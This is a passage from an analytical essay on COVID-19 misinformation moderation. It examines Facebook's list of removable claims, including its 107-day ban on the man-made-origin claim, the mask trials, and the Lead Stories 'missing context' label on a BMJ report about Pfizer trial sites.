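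Knight was right, so the penalty was wrongful. Twitter did not name the authority it had relied on, but the WHO had accepted the importance of aerosols 19 days before his tweet, and the CDC 12 days before. If the moderators were applying official advice, it was out of date.

The case of Maurice de Hond, a Dutch pollster and social geographer, is less clear. Boeke and Mittemeijer-Ooteman write in *The Governmental Fight Against Mis- and Disinformation During a Worldwide Health Crisis* that LinkedIn banned him because his articles on aerosols and ventilation departed from the WHO's position. NL Times (2021) confirms a temporary block in 2020 but gives no reason for it. De Hond told a Dutch parliamentary inquiry in July 2026 that at the time he had also opposed the 1.5-metre distancing rule, and had accepted €100,000 from a fellow opponent for a website and its marketing (Tweede Kamer, *Verslag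 van een openbaar verhoor*, 2026). LinkedIn may have been reacting to any of this.

Boeke and Mittemeijer-Ooteman also claim that platforms censored posts about aerosols "at scale". Their figures cover every kind of COVID-19 removal, so they don't show how many of the removed posts were about aerosols. Only a handful of penalties for saying that the virus was airborne are documented, and most people who contradicted the WHO probably faced nothing worse than having it publicly call their view misinformation.

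### The reversal on masks

On 29 February 2020 the US Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, told Americans on Twitter to stop buying masks. He wrote that masks did not protect the general public from the virus and that health workers needed them. A month later the WHO still advised people to wear a mask only if they were sick or caring for someone who was.

On 3 April the CDC recommended that everyone wear a cloth face covering in public, citing recent studies which showed that a significant share of infected people had no symptoms and that people could pass on the virus before they felt ill. Boeke and Mittemeijer-Ooteman object that no new evidence for masks had appeared. They are right that nobody had recently shown masks to work better than previously thought. But advice to mask only the sick assumes that the sick can be identified, and the new studies undermined that assumption. The evidence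 was not entirely new, since reports of transmission without symptoms dated from late January.

Officials had also mixed arguments about the supply of masks with arguments about whether they worked. LaCapria (2020), in *Facebook Fact-Checking Platform Dangerously Labels Mask Meme 'False,' Discourages Use of Masks*, maintains that the WHO only wanted to save masks for hospitals and never denied that they worked. Yet she quotes Mike Ryan, the head of its emergencies programme, as saying on 30 March that there was "no specific evidence" that mass mask-wearing had any potential benefit. Ryan also mentioned the global shortage, but someone who heard only his remark about evidence would reasonably have concluded that masks were useless.

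Facebook and Google banned advertisements for medical masks in March 2020 to stop sellers from exploiting the emergency. The bans were not accuracy rules, because they applied whether or not an advertisement was accurate.

LaCapria documents the case of an infographic that gave the probability of catching COVID-19 as 70 per cent if only the healthy person wore a mask, 5 per cent if only the infected person did, and 1.5 per cent if both did. On 4 May an Indian fact-checking site rated it false in a 211-word article. The site pointed out that the figures had no source and that the WHO advised healthy people to wear a mask only when caring for a patient. Facebook then showed the image under a "False information" label, with a note that its primary claims were factually inaccurate.

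The CDC had been recommending masks for a month by then, and the fact-check acknowledged that authorities around the world were encouraging them. The percentages deserved a warning, and a label reading "figures unsupported" would have been accurate. LaCapria reports that the original graphic dates from 2010, before the virus existed, and that its creator told a colleague of LaCapria's that relying on masks could give a false sense of security. But the actual label covered the whole image, including its advice to wear a mask.

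### What the trials found

Once the official advice had changed, people who doubted masks faced the same kind of moderation. In a Danish trial of about 6,000 people, 1.8 per cent of those advised to wear masks caught the virus, against 2.1 per cent of the others. The Oxford researchers Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson wrote about the trial under a headline saying that masks had no significant effect, and Facebook attached a fact-checkers' warning to the article. The headline was statistically correct, but many readers would have taken it to mean that masks do nothing. The trial could not show that, because its margin of error ran from a 46 per cent reduction in infections to a 23 per cent increase, and it did not measure whether masks protect other people.

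A much larger trial in Bangladesh tested the effect of masks on whole communities. Jason Abaluck, an economist at Yale, and his colleagues randomly assigned 600 villages, with about 340,000 adults, either to a campaign of free masks and reminders or to no campaign. Proper mask-wearing rose from 13 per cent to 42 per cent. Symptomatic infections confirmed by blood tests fell by about 9 per cent overall and by 11 per cent in villages that received surgical masks. Among people over 60 in those villages, they fell by 35 per cent. The result for cloth masks, which the CDC had recommended in April 2020, was too uncertain to distinguish from no effect. More than half the people in the campaign villages still went without a mask, so the trial measured the effect of promoting masks, and universal wearing might have done more.

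In 2023 Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, updated its review of physical measures against respiratory viruses, with Jefferson as lead author. The review combined the Bangladesh and Danish results with other trials, many of them on influenza, and concluded that wearing masks in the community probably makes little or no difference to the spread of flu-like or COVID-like illness. Jefferson was blunter in an interview, saying there was "just no evidence" that masks made any difference.

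Cochrane's editor-in-chief, Karla Soares-Weiser, responded in March 2023 that it was inaccurate and misleading to read the review as showing that masks do not work. She said it had examined whether programmes to promote masks slow the spread of respiratory viruses, and that the results were inconclusive. Many participants in the trials had not worn the masks they received. She and the review's lead author thus disagreed in public about what it showed, three years after fact-checkers began rating claims about masks true or false.

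## Facebook's list of removable COVID-19 claims

Facebook kept a list of COVID-19 claims that it considered dangerous and deleted posts that made them, a harsher measure than the fact-checkers' warning labels. By 2022 the list had about 80 entries, and between March 2020 and July 2022 the company removed 27 million pieces of content from Facebook and Instagram for COVID-19 misinformation. Facebook removed the claim that the virus was man-made from its list after 107 days. Many other claims on the list, such as the claim that vaccines contained microchips, are false.

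### How a claim got onto the list

Meta (2022), Facebook's parent company, described the history of its misinformation policy when it asked for advice from its Oversight Board, a body it had created to review its removal decisions. Before the pandemic, the company normally deleted a false post only if a local partner with relevant expertise warned that the specific post could lead to physical harm. It made two brief exceptions in 2019, in Pakistan after deadly attacks on polio vaccinators and in Samoa during a measles epidemic. On 28 January 2020 it adopted a general rule for health emergencies, under which it would remove a claim everywhere if health authorities told it that the claim was false and could directly contribute to a risk of imminent physical harm.

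Meta relied on the WHO, the CDC and similar bodies to judge whether claims were true, which makes its rule a clear example of a consensus test. According to the Oversight Board's *Removal of COVID-19 misinformation* (April 2023), Meta itself picked out claims circulating on its platforms and put them to a health authority. In one exchange, it asked whether the claim that COVID-19 vaccines cause heart attacks was false and whether it could lead people to refuse vaccination. The authority replied that there was no evidence for the claim and that unfounded fear of heart attacks could put people off the vaccine. It also mentioned reported cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, especially in teenage boys and young adults. The answer was careful, but a list of forbidden claims would leave out the part about myocarditis, and "no evidence" is a weaker finding than "false".

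By June 2022 the list included the claims that COVID-19 cannot spread through the air and that wearing a mask properly does not help to prevent its spread. The WHO's post of March 2020 and the US Surgeon General's tweet of February 2020 had come close to making these claims, so someone who repeated either statement in 2022 risked having the post removed. Meta said in its request that it had understood from health experts in January 2020 that the disease was airborne, two months before the WHO denied it. However, Meta wrote this in 2022, and its account of those conversations may reflect what it learned later.

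The exceptions let users ask questions, speculate or express uncertainty, so "Do vaccines cause autism?" could stay up but a flat assertion that they do could not. Users could also joke, criticise political decisions, and describe what had happened to a named person as long as they made no categorical claim. An early warning would have stayed up if its writer had phrased it cautiously, but people often pass on alarming news without that caution.

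Meta gave a profile, page or group a strike for each removal and for each post that fact-checkers had rated false or altered. After a number of strikes that it kept secret, Meta stopped recommending the account, cut off its income from the platform and showed visitors a notice that the account had shared misinformation. Rosen warned in February 2021 that Meta could remove accounts from Facebook and Instagram if they repeatedly shared listed claims.

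### The claim that the virus was man-made

On 8 February 2021, after consulting the WHO and other health organisations, Facebook added the claim that COVID-19 is "man-made or manufactured" to its list of removable claims, along with claims that vaccines were toxic or caused autism. On 26 May it took the man-made claim off the list, citing "ongoing investigations into the origin of COVID-19" and the advice of public health experts.

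The scientific evidence had changed little in between. The day after the February announcement, an international team sent to Wuhan by the WHO said a laboratory incident was extremely unlikely to have started the pandemic. When the team's report came out on 30 March, the WHO's director-general said all hypotheses remained open and a laboratory origin needed further investigation. In mid-May, 18 scientists published a letter in Science asking for a proper inquiry into both a natural and a laboratory origin. The closest thing to new evidence was a Wall Street Journal report that three researchers at the Wuhan Institute of Virology had sought hospital care in November 2019, and that was suggestive at most.

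On the day Facebook stopped removing claims that COVID-19 was man-made, President Joe Biden ordered US intelligence agencies to report on the virus's origin within 90 days. Reuters' *Facebook no longer banning posts calling coronavirus 'man-made'* (2021) reported the rule change alongside that order, while Associated Press (2021) described rising pressure worldwide for an investigation. Morris (2021), in *Facebook will no longer remove claims that COVID-19 is man-made*, noted that questions about the origin had become more pronounced in the previous week. Facebook had relied on agreement among responsible people that nobody had made the virus, and by late May too many of them wanted the question reopened. A rule based on consensus can therefore make a claim removable in April and acceptable in June without any new finding about it.

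The entry had never fitted the second half of the rule either. The health experts whom Meta consulted in early 2020 named the kinds of claim that could lead to imminent physical harm: false cures, claims that discourage treatment, bad advice on prevention, and false information about access to care or the location and severity of an outbreak. A theory about the virus's origin fits none of these categories. It could still do harm, and the civil rights organisation Asian Americans Advancing Justice told the Oversight Board that Asian Americans had been scapegoated for bringing the virus to the country. But Rosen's announcement didn't explain why this claim was dangerous. Facebook would probably never have listed it if the company had required a specific account of how the claim could lead to injury.

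Not every removal under the entry was wrong. A post that flatly asserted that scientists had manufactured the virus went well beyond the evidence of early 2021, but it was reasonable to treat a laboratory origin as a serious possibility. Facebook's exception for speculation should have protected posts that did so, if the exception already applied and moderators followed it. Nobody outside the company can check whether it did, because Meta's quarterly enforcement reports contained no figures for its misinformation rule or for individual claims.

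### Where the origin question stands

A virus that nobody made can still escape from a laboratory, for instance if a researcher catches one collected from bats. Facebook's entry covered only the claim that the COVID-19 virus was manufactured, although the Associated Press described it as a ban on the claim that the virus was created in a Chinese laboratory.

In a declassified report of June 2023, almost all US intelligence agencies judged that the virus was not genetically engineered, but they disagree about whether it escaped from a laboratory. The FBI favoured a laboratory-related origin with moderate confidence, and the Department of Energy did so with low confidence. Four other agencies and the National Intelligence Council leaned towards natural infection, also with low confidence. The CIA, previously undecided, announced in January 2025 that it considered a research-related origin more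 likely than a natural one, again with low confidence, and that both remained plausible.

In June 2025, the WHO's scientific advisory group on the origins of new pathogens reported that the weight of available evidence suggested the virus had jumped to humans from animals, either directly from bats or through another species. The group could neither investigate nor rule out a laboratory accident because China had not supplied the requested information.

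The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a laboratory escape as the true origin of the pandemic, which goes well beyond what the CIA was willing to say. In June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, released declassified documents about the pandemic's origin. According to IANS's *Tulsi Gabbard releases declassified documents alleging Fauci influenced Covid origin assessments* (2026), she said they showed that Anthony Fauci, formerly the government's leading infectious disease official, had influenced the agencies' assessments and later denied such contacts under oath. Her allegation concerns how the agencies formed their views and, even if correct, does not establish where the virus came from. The argument over unreleased records continued in November, when Kamb's *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records* (2026), written for the campaign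 group U.S. Right to Know, reported a retired officer's objections.

The claim on Facebook's list went from false to undecided, and it is still undecided. The narrower claim that someone built the virus has less support today than the idea that a virus escaped from a lab.

### Listed claims that stayed false

Hydroxychloroquine is a malaria drug that many people promoted as a cure for COVID-19 in 2020. RECOVERY, a large trial in British hospitals, gave it to 1,561 randomly chosen patients and compared them with 3,155 who received usual care. Within 28 days, 27 per cent of the patients given the drug had died, against 25 per cent of the others. The death rate with the drug was 1.09 times the rate without it, with a margin of error from 0.97 to 1.23, so the drug may have done some harm and could at best have reduced deaths by about 3 per cent.

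Facebook's entry, as Meta worded it in 2022, covered claims that something *guaranteed* recovery or prevention before regulators had approved it, so people could still say that the drug looked promising. Even so, Facebook wrongly removed a French post that called hydroxychloroquine with an antibiotic, azithromycin, a cure, and in January 2021 the Oversight Board told it to restore the post. The Board questioned whether the post would cause harm. French pharmacies did not sell the drugs without a prescription, so it was unclear why readers would drop their precautions for a cure they could not get. Facebook put the post back but kept its rule, replying that people who believe in a cure are less likely to keep their distance or wear a mask. That is a sensible argument about cures in general, but it does not answer the Board's point about this post.

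Ivermectin, a drug against parasites, had a better case at first. Some early studies reported striking benefits, but one of the most influential was withdrawn in July 2021 after readers found signs of fabricated data. The TOGETHER trial in Brazil then gave either ivermectin or a placebo to 1,358 outpatients at high risk of severe disease. In the ivermectin group, 14.7 per cent were admitted to hospital or spent a long time under observation in an emergency unit, compared with 16.3 per cent in the placebo group. The ratio of the two rates was 0.90, with a margin of error from 0.70 to 1.16, so the trial could not exclude a modest benefit. Larger trials have since found no benefit that mattered to patients. Calling ivermectin promising in early 2021 was a reasonable reading of the published studies and did not break the rule, unlike calling it a guaranteed cure.

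In December 2020 Kang-Xing Jin, Facebook's head of health, announced that the company would remove claims that the vaccines contained microchips "or anything else that isn't on the official vaccine ingredient list", as quoted by KFF Health News. Banning the microchip claim was safe even without a trial, because no plausible discovery could have made the claim true, but the rest of the rule was too broad. In August 2021 Japan suspended about 1.6 million doses of Moderna's vaccine after finding particles in some vials, which turned out to be stainless steel. Facebook probably wouldn't have deleted reports of an official suspension, but a pharmacist who had posted about the particles a week earlier would have broken the rule as Jin stated it.

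Facebook also failed to remove some false claims on its list. PolitiFact reported that Earthley, a wellness company, had promoted a vitamin D cream and an elderberry elixir as help against the coronavirus. The Federal Trade Commission mentioned the promotional post in a warning letter. Nearly a year later, the company was still posting misleading material about vaccines on Facebook and evading moderation by misspelling "vaccine".

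### Harm from false posts and from accurate ones

A list of false claims can do little about a true story that frightens people for no good reason. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand compared these two kinds of content in a 2024 paper in Science. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024), a release from Allen and Rand's university, describes the method. In randomised experiments, the researchers showed thousands of people headlines from 130 vaccine stories and measured how each headline changed their intention to get vaccinated. The best predictor of a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine was bad for health. The researchers then used crowd ratings and language-processing software to estimate the effect of each of the 13,206 vaccine-related links that were widely viewed on Facebook in the first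 three months of 2021, and weighted each estimate by the number of people who had seen the link.

Links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation did more damage per view, but they received only 8.7 million of 2.7 billion views, or 0.3 per cent. CIDRAP's *Study*, a news report on the paper, states that flagged links lowered the intention to vaccinate by 0.05 percentage points per US Facebook user, while unflagged links that cast doubt on vaccines lowered it by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much. The most viewed link was a Chicago Tribune story about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after his vaccination. Its headline mentioned that the CDC was looking into the death, and the article acknowledged that the cause was uncertain. The story had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links together.

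The list may still have been useful, because Facebook was already demoting flagged links and deleting posts with listed claims, which may partly explain why so few people saw them. The study covered only links, so it left out false claims that spread as plain text, pictures or videos. It also measured what people said they intended to do rather than what they did. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024) quotes what Allen called a back-of-the-envelope estimate that about 3 million more Americans might have been vaccinated without the unflagged content.

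Other experiments make Allen's estimate of 3 million harder to rely on. De Saint Laurent, Murphy and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions*, found that seeing one true or false item about vaccination did not significantly change people's willingness to have a COVID-19 vaccine. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement of the American Psychological Association, concludes from the experiments it reviews that misinformation has a small average effect on intentions. These results are compatible with Allen's, because a small effect per person can still matter when tens of millions of people see the same headline.

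Extending an accuracy rule to such stories would be risky, because a report that a young doctor died after a vaccination and that officials are investigating could also be the first public sign of a real side effect. Meta had already imposed a milder sanction on some of these stories. In its 2022 request, it said that it reduced the distribution of "shocking stories" about vaccines, including ones about "potentially true events". Allen prefers to let users add context, as in the Community Notes system that Meta began to adopt in the United States in 2025.

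### The Oversight Board's opinion

In July 2022, Meta asked its Oversight Board whether it still needed the list or whether labelling or demoting false claims would now be enough (Clegg, 2022, *Meta Asks Oversight Board to Advise on COVID-19 Misinformation Policies*).

The Oversight Board advised Meta in April 2023 to keep removing the listed claims for as long as the WHO's declaration of a global emergency lasted. It found the softer measures weak. Fact-checkers never reached the overwhelming majority of posts in their queue, and users could not appeal a demotion. Meta's own research had found that neutral labels, which pointed people to official information without judging the post, had no detectable effect on whether people shared misinformation. Meta also insisted on one policy for the whole world, although vaccination and health care differed enormously between countries. The Board called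 its opinion a compromise that might not match every member's view.

The Oversight Board criticized how Meta had maintained the list. Meta said it had no information that any listed claim had stopped being false, but it had not asked the health authorities again. By then it had already changed its position on at least two claims, one about the virus's origin and one about its death rate. The public list had no record of changes, so users could not see when Meta had added or dropped an entry.

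The Board therefore asked Meta to reassess each of the 80 claims at regular intervals, such as every three or six months. It also asked Meta to hear dissenting scientists, let the public challenge entries, and explain each decision. The Board wanted Meta to state that "false" meant false by the best evidence available when it last re-evaluated the policy.

Two weeks later, on 5 May, the WHO ended the emergency. Meta replied in June, in an update to *Oversight Board Selects a PAO on the Removal of COVID-19 Misinformation*. It refused to review the individual claims, saying the Board's recommendation had assumed a continuing emergency. It would now remove COVID-19 misinformation only in countries that still had a declared emergency, and only when someone alerted it to a post. The rules no longer applied in the United States, as Engadget's *Meta rolls back COVID-19 misinformation rules in many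 countries* reported.

Meta accepted in full the proposed definition of "false", which ties falsity to the date of the last review. The definition therefore depends on the quality of the reviews, and Meta had just declined to hold one. Skipping the review made little practical difference to most users, since the company had stopped deleting their posts. But it meant that nobody checked how many of the 80 verdicts had held up, which would have given unusually good evidence of how often a consensus test is wrong.

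### What the restoration figures can show

Meta removed 27 million pieces of content and restored 1.3 million of them, or 4.8 per cent, after appeals. This percentage is not an error rate, because Meta did not guarantee a review to users who objected, and the Board's opinion does not give the number who appealed or the number of appeals that Meta examined. If users had appealed against one removal in five and Meta had reviewed half of those appeals, it would have reversed 48 per cent of the 2.7 million removals it reviewed. If it had reviewed every removal, it would have reversed 4.8 per cent. The published figures fit both cases. Even the higher rate would be weak evidence about removals that nobody contested, because people whose posts broke no rule are probably more likely to appeal.

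The restorations also count errors in applying the list, whereas Facebook's mistake over the virus's origin was in the list itself. An appeal could correct a moderator who had misapplied the list, for example by deleting an obvious joke about a celebrity's blood curing COVID-19. It offered much less to someone who had written in March 2021 that the virus was man-made, because that post did make a listed claim and a reviewer following the rules would have upheld its removal. When Facebook dropped the entry in May, it said that it would no longer remove such posts, but its announcement did not mention restoring those already deleted or cancelling the resulting strikes.

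## An accurate BMJ report labelled as missing context

Facebook could also penalise posts in which nobody had found anything false. Its fact-checkers could rate a post "missing context" if it might mislead people who did not know more. In November 2021 one of them gave that rating to an investigation in the BMJ, a British medical journal, into a contractor on the trial of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine. The journal and the fact-checker disagreed about whether an article can mislead without containing an error. No official body later changed its mind about the vaccine, so this is not a case of a minority theory that was later accepted.

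### The evidence from Ventavia

Ventavia Research Group ran three of the trial's 153 sites, all in Texas. In September 2020 it hired Brook Jackson, who had more than 15 years' experience in clinical research, as a regional director. Thacker's *Researcher blows the whistle on data integrity issues in Pfizer’s vaccine trial* reports that she spent two weeks warning her superiors about poor practice. On 25 September she complained to the US medicines regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and Ventavia fired her that afternoon.

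Jackson gave the BMJ dozens of internal documents, photographs, recordings and emails. Her most serious allegation concerned blinding, the rule that participants and most staff must not know whether a participant received the vaccine or a placebo. She said Ventavia had left printouts showing each person's treatment in charts that blinded staff could open. The company did not tell staff to remove the printouts until two months into recruitment, when about 1,000 people had enrolled.

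Some of the other evidence came from Ventavia's own managers. In a recorded meeting, an executive said the company could not quantify the errors it was finding in its paperwork. A task list from August 2020 named three staff members with whom to "Go over e-diary issue/falsifying data, etc." ICON, a research company working with Pfizer on the trial, emailed Ventavia about more than 100 data queries that had gone unanswered for over three days, although the deadline was 24 hours. At least two concerned participants with severe reactions. A former employee told Thacker that Ventavia sometimes had too few staff to swab everyone with COVID-like symptoms. Missed swabs could directly affect the result, because the trial measured the vaccine's success by counting confirmed symptomatic infections.

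An FDA inspector called Jackson a few days after her complaint, but she heard nothing more after that. The agency inspected nine of the trial's sites, none of them Ventavia's.

At the time of the complaint, Ventavia had enrolled more than 1,000 of the trial's roughly 44,000 participants, a little over 2 per cent. The final number is unknown. The BMJ's *Responses to BMJ investigation* reports that another former employee said it was much higher, and that neither Ventavia nor Pfizer would help to clarify it. Pfizer also did not answer when the BMJ asked whether it had used the Ventavia data in its analyses.

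Thacker reported Jackson's allegation that Ventavia had falsified data, but he did not establish which data or what became of them. Ventavia says the allegations proved unsubstantiated. Thacker did not write that the trial's result was wrong, that the vaccine was unsafe or ineffective, or that Pfizer's own staff had falsified anything. The article was therefore accurate as a report of what Jackson alleged and what her documents contained, but it did not prove that every allegation was true.

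### The fact-check and the label

Lead Stories, an American company that Meta paid to check posts, published its verdict eight days after the article. In *British Medical Journal Did Not Reveal Disqualifying And Ignored Reports Of Flaws* (2021), managing editor Dean Miller concluded that the BMJ had not revealed flaws that both disqualified the contractor's results and had been ignored by Pfizer and the FDA. Pfizer told him it had investigated a complaint in 2020, made corrections where necessary and found nothing to invalidate the data. The FDA said it had full confidence in the data.

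Thacker had never claimed that the flaws disqualified the results. But he came close to accusing the FDA of ignoring the problems when he complained that it had failed to inspect, so Miller's second point was a more direct reply to the article than his first.

Facebook then began showing a notice when people shared the article: "Missing context … Independent fact-checkers say this information could mislead people." Coombes and Davies (2022), in *Facebook versus the BMJ*, report that some readers could not share it at all. Facebook warned others that people who repeatedly shared "false information" might have their posts moved lower in the news feed. It also told the administrators of a private group for people with lasting neurological problems after vaccination that a post linking to the article was "partly false", a separate and harsher rating that Lead Stories had not given.

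Whether Facebook also showed the article to fewer people is unresolved. Under the policy that Lead Stories cites, only the ratings "false", "altered" and "partly false" reduced a post's reach. Coombes and Davies, who both work for the BMJ, maintain in *In trying to tackle fake news, Facebook is cracking down* (2022) that Facebook did limit the article's distribution. The Oversight Board later said that Meta demoted content that fact-checkers had labelled, and gave "missing context" as an example of a rating, but it was describing the system in general. Miller told the BMJ that he believed the rating brought only a flag, but added "I may be wrong". If Facebook treated some copies as "partly false", as its message to the group suggests, its policy would have reduced their reach.

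The article still had more than 3.5 million hits, according to *Viral Suppression*, an essay by a professor of science policy at University College London who interviewed both sides. By late January 2022, Lead Stories had counted 123,770 likes, shares and comments on Facebook. Lead Stories cites this count as proof that nobody censored the BMJ, and it does rule out anything like suppression. But the count includes the eight days before the label, and it doesn't measure how many people saw the warning and decided not to share.

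### Whether anyone changed the label

A publisher that disputed a rating had to appeal to the fact-checker that had given it. The BMJ appealed to Lead Stories, which declined to change anything. On 17 December 2021 Fiona Godlee, the journal's outgoing editor, and Kamran Abbasi, her successor, wrote an open letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They called the fact-check "inaccurate, incompetent and irresponsible", according to The BMJ's *Editors ask Mark Zuckerberg to correct errors*. They complained mainly that Lead Stories had identified no errors, yet had stamped "Flaws Reviewed" across a picture of the article and put the words "hoax-alert" in the web address of its fact-check.

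When the BMJ approached Meta, the company replied that fact-checkers chose their ratings independently. The International Fact-Checking Network, which certifies fact-checkers, referred the journal back to Facebook. The Oversight Board refused the BMJ's appeal because its decisions did not cover fact-checking labels. The BMJ also complained to the network that Lead Stories had taken a position on vaccination. *Lead Stories* (Susca, 2022), the network's May 2022 assessment of the company, found it compliant with the code of principles, but the assessment reviewed the company's work as a whole and did not rule on the BMJ article.

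Cohen (2021), in *Facebook troubles at the Ministry of Truth*, wrote that Facebook had removed the label and accepted that it should "probably" not have flagged the article. Cohen seems to have confused this case with that of Cochrane, the organisation behind the disputed review of masks. For two weeks in 2021, Instagram warned users who tagged Cochrane that it had posted false content, and Lead Stories, rather than Facebook, said Instagram should probably not be blocking Cochrane. Coombes and Davies reported on 19 January 2022, after Cohen's post, that readers were still having trouble sharing the BMJ article, and ten days later that Facebook was still obscuring it.

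When asked about a lawsuit in February 2022, the BMJ said it was "considering all available options", according to Just the News' *Medical journal hints at Facebook lawsuit* (2022). Lead Stories has left its verdict online with a note saying it stands by its reporting. Neither company appears to have announced any change to the rating. In January 2025 Meta said it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, according to Dawn's *Meta scales back fact-checking* (2025). It is unclear whether the old labels were removed too.

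### The case for the label

Lead Stories had evidence that readers had drawn a false conclusion from the BMJ report. Officials often lack such evidence when they call a true statement misleading. Lead Stories' *Context Matters* (2022) collects examples. The official Twitter account of Sputnik V, a rival Russian vaccine, told its followers that according to the BMJ "Pfizer falsified data". Florian Philippot, a French politician, called for France to suspend the Pfizer vaccine. One Facebook post claimed that the vaccine had won approval by fraud. A Canadian fake news site invented a story that Pfizer's chief executive was under arrest, linked to the BMJ for support and received almost 50,000 engagements on Facebook.

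The BMJ had made these misreadings easy. Its headline placed the problems in "Pfizer's vaccine trial", and the Facebook preview did not show that they concerned three sites. Miller (2021), in *Lead Stories' Response To BMJ Open Letter*, rightly suggested that "data integrity issues at 3 of 153 Pfizer trial sites" would have been less misleading. Thacker had also not asked Ventavia or Pfizer for comment before publication, though the BMJ's guidelines on criticising health professionals warn against trial by media. The journal contacted the companies afterwards and posted what it learned in a response below the article, where probably few of the article's millions of visitors saw it.

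Scientists with no connection to Lead Stories had similar objections. Miguel Hernán, an epidemiologist at Harvard, called the BMJ report irresponsible. He argued that the journal should have led with the number of sites and the likelihood that the problems made the vaccine look worse than it was. Random errors, such as mislabelled samples, do tend to blur the difference between the vaccinated and placebo groups. But broken blinding could make the vaccine look better than it was, because staff who know who had it may be slower to test those people.

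The BMJ's reputation also made a misreading more persuasive. *Viral Suppression* quotes Alan Duke, the editor-in-chief of Lead Stories, as saying that the journal's name made the story "more effective in the hands of the anti-vaxxers". A fact-checker that can act only on false statements can do nothing about a story like this. Yet the Facebook study by Allen and her colleagues suggests that accurate but alarming stories put far more people off vaccination than flagged falsehoods did. A label is a modest response to this problem, since it leaves the story in place and adds information.

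### The case against it

To explain how true facts can mislead, Lead Stories invented a news item about a fireman at a deadly house fire. In it, witnesses had seen a man loitering nearby with an axe, police suspected arson, and onlookers thought his presence was linked to the fire. Every sentence could be true, but the item left out the man's job, the one fact that would have corrected the reader's impression.

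Thacker had left out much less. He stated that Ventavia ran three of the 153 sites, that it had enrolled more than 1,000 of the 44,000 participants, and that Jackson had worked there for two weeks. He also reported a former employee's account that Pfizer had learned of the problems soon after Jackson's dismissal and that an audit had followed. Most of the context missing from the headline and preview was therefore in the article. The article lacked the companies' replies and some discussion of whether the problems could have changed the trial's result.

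One sentence under the link could have supplied most of the missing context by saying that the allegations concern three of 153 sites and do not show that the vaccine is unsafe or ineffective. Facebook instead used a general warning, and in some cases the words "false information". Lead Stories holds that an author has done something wrong when a headline or article leads many readers to conclude things the author never wrote. By that standard, Facebook's notices were at least as bad as the BMJ's headline. Cohen, for example, took the label to mean that Facebook was accusing the BMJ of spreading misinformation. Duke conceded that Facebook's messages about labels could sound "overly aggressive and scary", but said his company could not change them.

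The label also affected the wrong people. Howard Kaplan, a retired dentist in Israel, was warned that his posts might become less visible after he posted a link to the article in a private group. A fact-checker could instead have rated false any post that wrongly claimed Pfizer had falsified its data.

Judging an article by how its worst readers use it would endanger medical journalism. Any report of failings in a vaccine trial is useful to people who oppose vaccines, however carefully its author writes. Children's Health Defense, an anti-vaccine group, copied the BMJ's article word for word in breach of its licence, and Lead Stories then cited the copy as a reason for the BMJ to review its editorial policies. If such misuse counts against an author, the only reliable way to avoid a penalty is not to publish. The BMJ was large enough to fight back, but a junior researcher with similar documents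 might drop the story.

A better standard is whether an important omission would leave an ordinary reader of the whole article with a false belief. The BMJ's article mostly meets this standard. Its headline is harder to judge, but it deserved a correction more than a warning. The notice discouraged people from sharing an accurate report, so it was a wrongful penalty, though a mild one.

### Who decides which context is essential

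Lead Stories chose the rating in this case, and Meta, a client, provided much of its income. Gary Schwitzer, who publishes reviews of health journalism, told the BMJ that contractors in this position feel pressure to find problems. Lead Stories says that Meta has no influence over what it checks or concludes, and nothing suggests that Meta asked for this rating.

Lead Stories' choice of context is easier to criticise. It told readers that Jackson did not "express unreserved support" for COVID vaccines on Twitter, citing tweets she had posted after the BMJ article appeared, including her opinion of a *Sesame Street* episode about vaccination. That opinion had no bearing on whether Ventavia left treatment records in patients' charts.

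Much of the remaining context came from the accused companies. Ventavia told Lead Stories that Jackson's job had nothing to do with the trial. To its credit, Lead Stories also showed readers a company email welcoming her to the trial team. But it could not check Pfizer's assurance that nothing had compromised the data. Douglas Drevets, an infectious disease specialist whom Miller consulted, thought later studies had firmly established the vaccine's safety and efficacy. He also suggested that Pfizer repeat its analysis without Ventavia's participants and show whether the result changed. That analysis would have been the most useful context, and only Pfizer could have supplied it.

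### Journals, advertisers and companies

A speaker's responsibility for the false conclusions readers draw depends on what the speaker gains from them and whether anyone else can correct them. A journal rarely controls the facts it reports. Other scientists can dispute its account, as Hernán did within a day, and the subjects of a story can publish their own evidence. The right remedy for a misleading headline is usually a reply or a clarification. *Viral Suppression* fairly criticises the BMJ for never issuing a statement that its article was about the oversight of trials and not the vaccine's effectiveness.

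Advertisers can increase sales by leaving consumers with a false inference, so American regulators judge an advertisement by the overall impression it leaves on a reasonable consumer, even if each sentence is true. The Sputnik V account was promoting a competing product when it replaced Ventavia with Pfizer in Jackson's allegations. That claim was false, but a carefully worded tweet that left the same impression would have deserved the same treatment. Two days later the account acknowledged that some posts "may exaggerate alleged violations", then attacked the Pfizer vaccine over its declining efficacy.

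A company describing its own product should face the strictest standard, because it may be the only one that knows what is missing. Pfizer received a complaint about a Texas site in September 2020. In December it gave the FDA's outside advisers a briefing document on the vaccine that did not mention problems at Ventavia, according to Thacker. Pfizer says the FDA had been notified, so it may not have hidden anything from the regulator, and it may have judged the problems too small to matter. But the advisers could not assess that judgement without knowing about the complaint. A company's own records can be used to test whether an omission was misleading, which also matters for the US laws on AI developers' misleading statements about risk. The same test would not suit the BMJ, which did not hold the missing facts. When it asked for them after publication, Pfizer answered only in part and Ventavia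 did not reply.

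## California's law on what doctors could say about COVID-19

In 2022 California passed Assembly Bill 2098, which made it unprofessional conduct for a doctor to give a patient misinformation about COVID-19. The law gave medical regulators power over the livelihoods of doctors who did so, and it defined misinformation partly by whether a claim contradicted scientific consensus. Two federal judges disagreed about whether doctors could tell what the law prohibited. The legislature repealed it in 2023, before an appeals court had settled the question.

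### What the law prohibited

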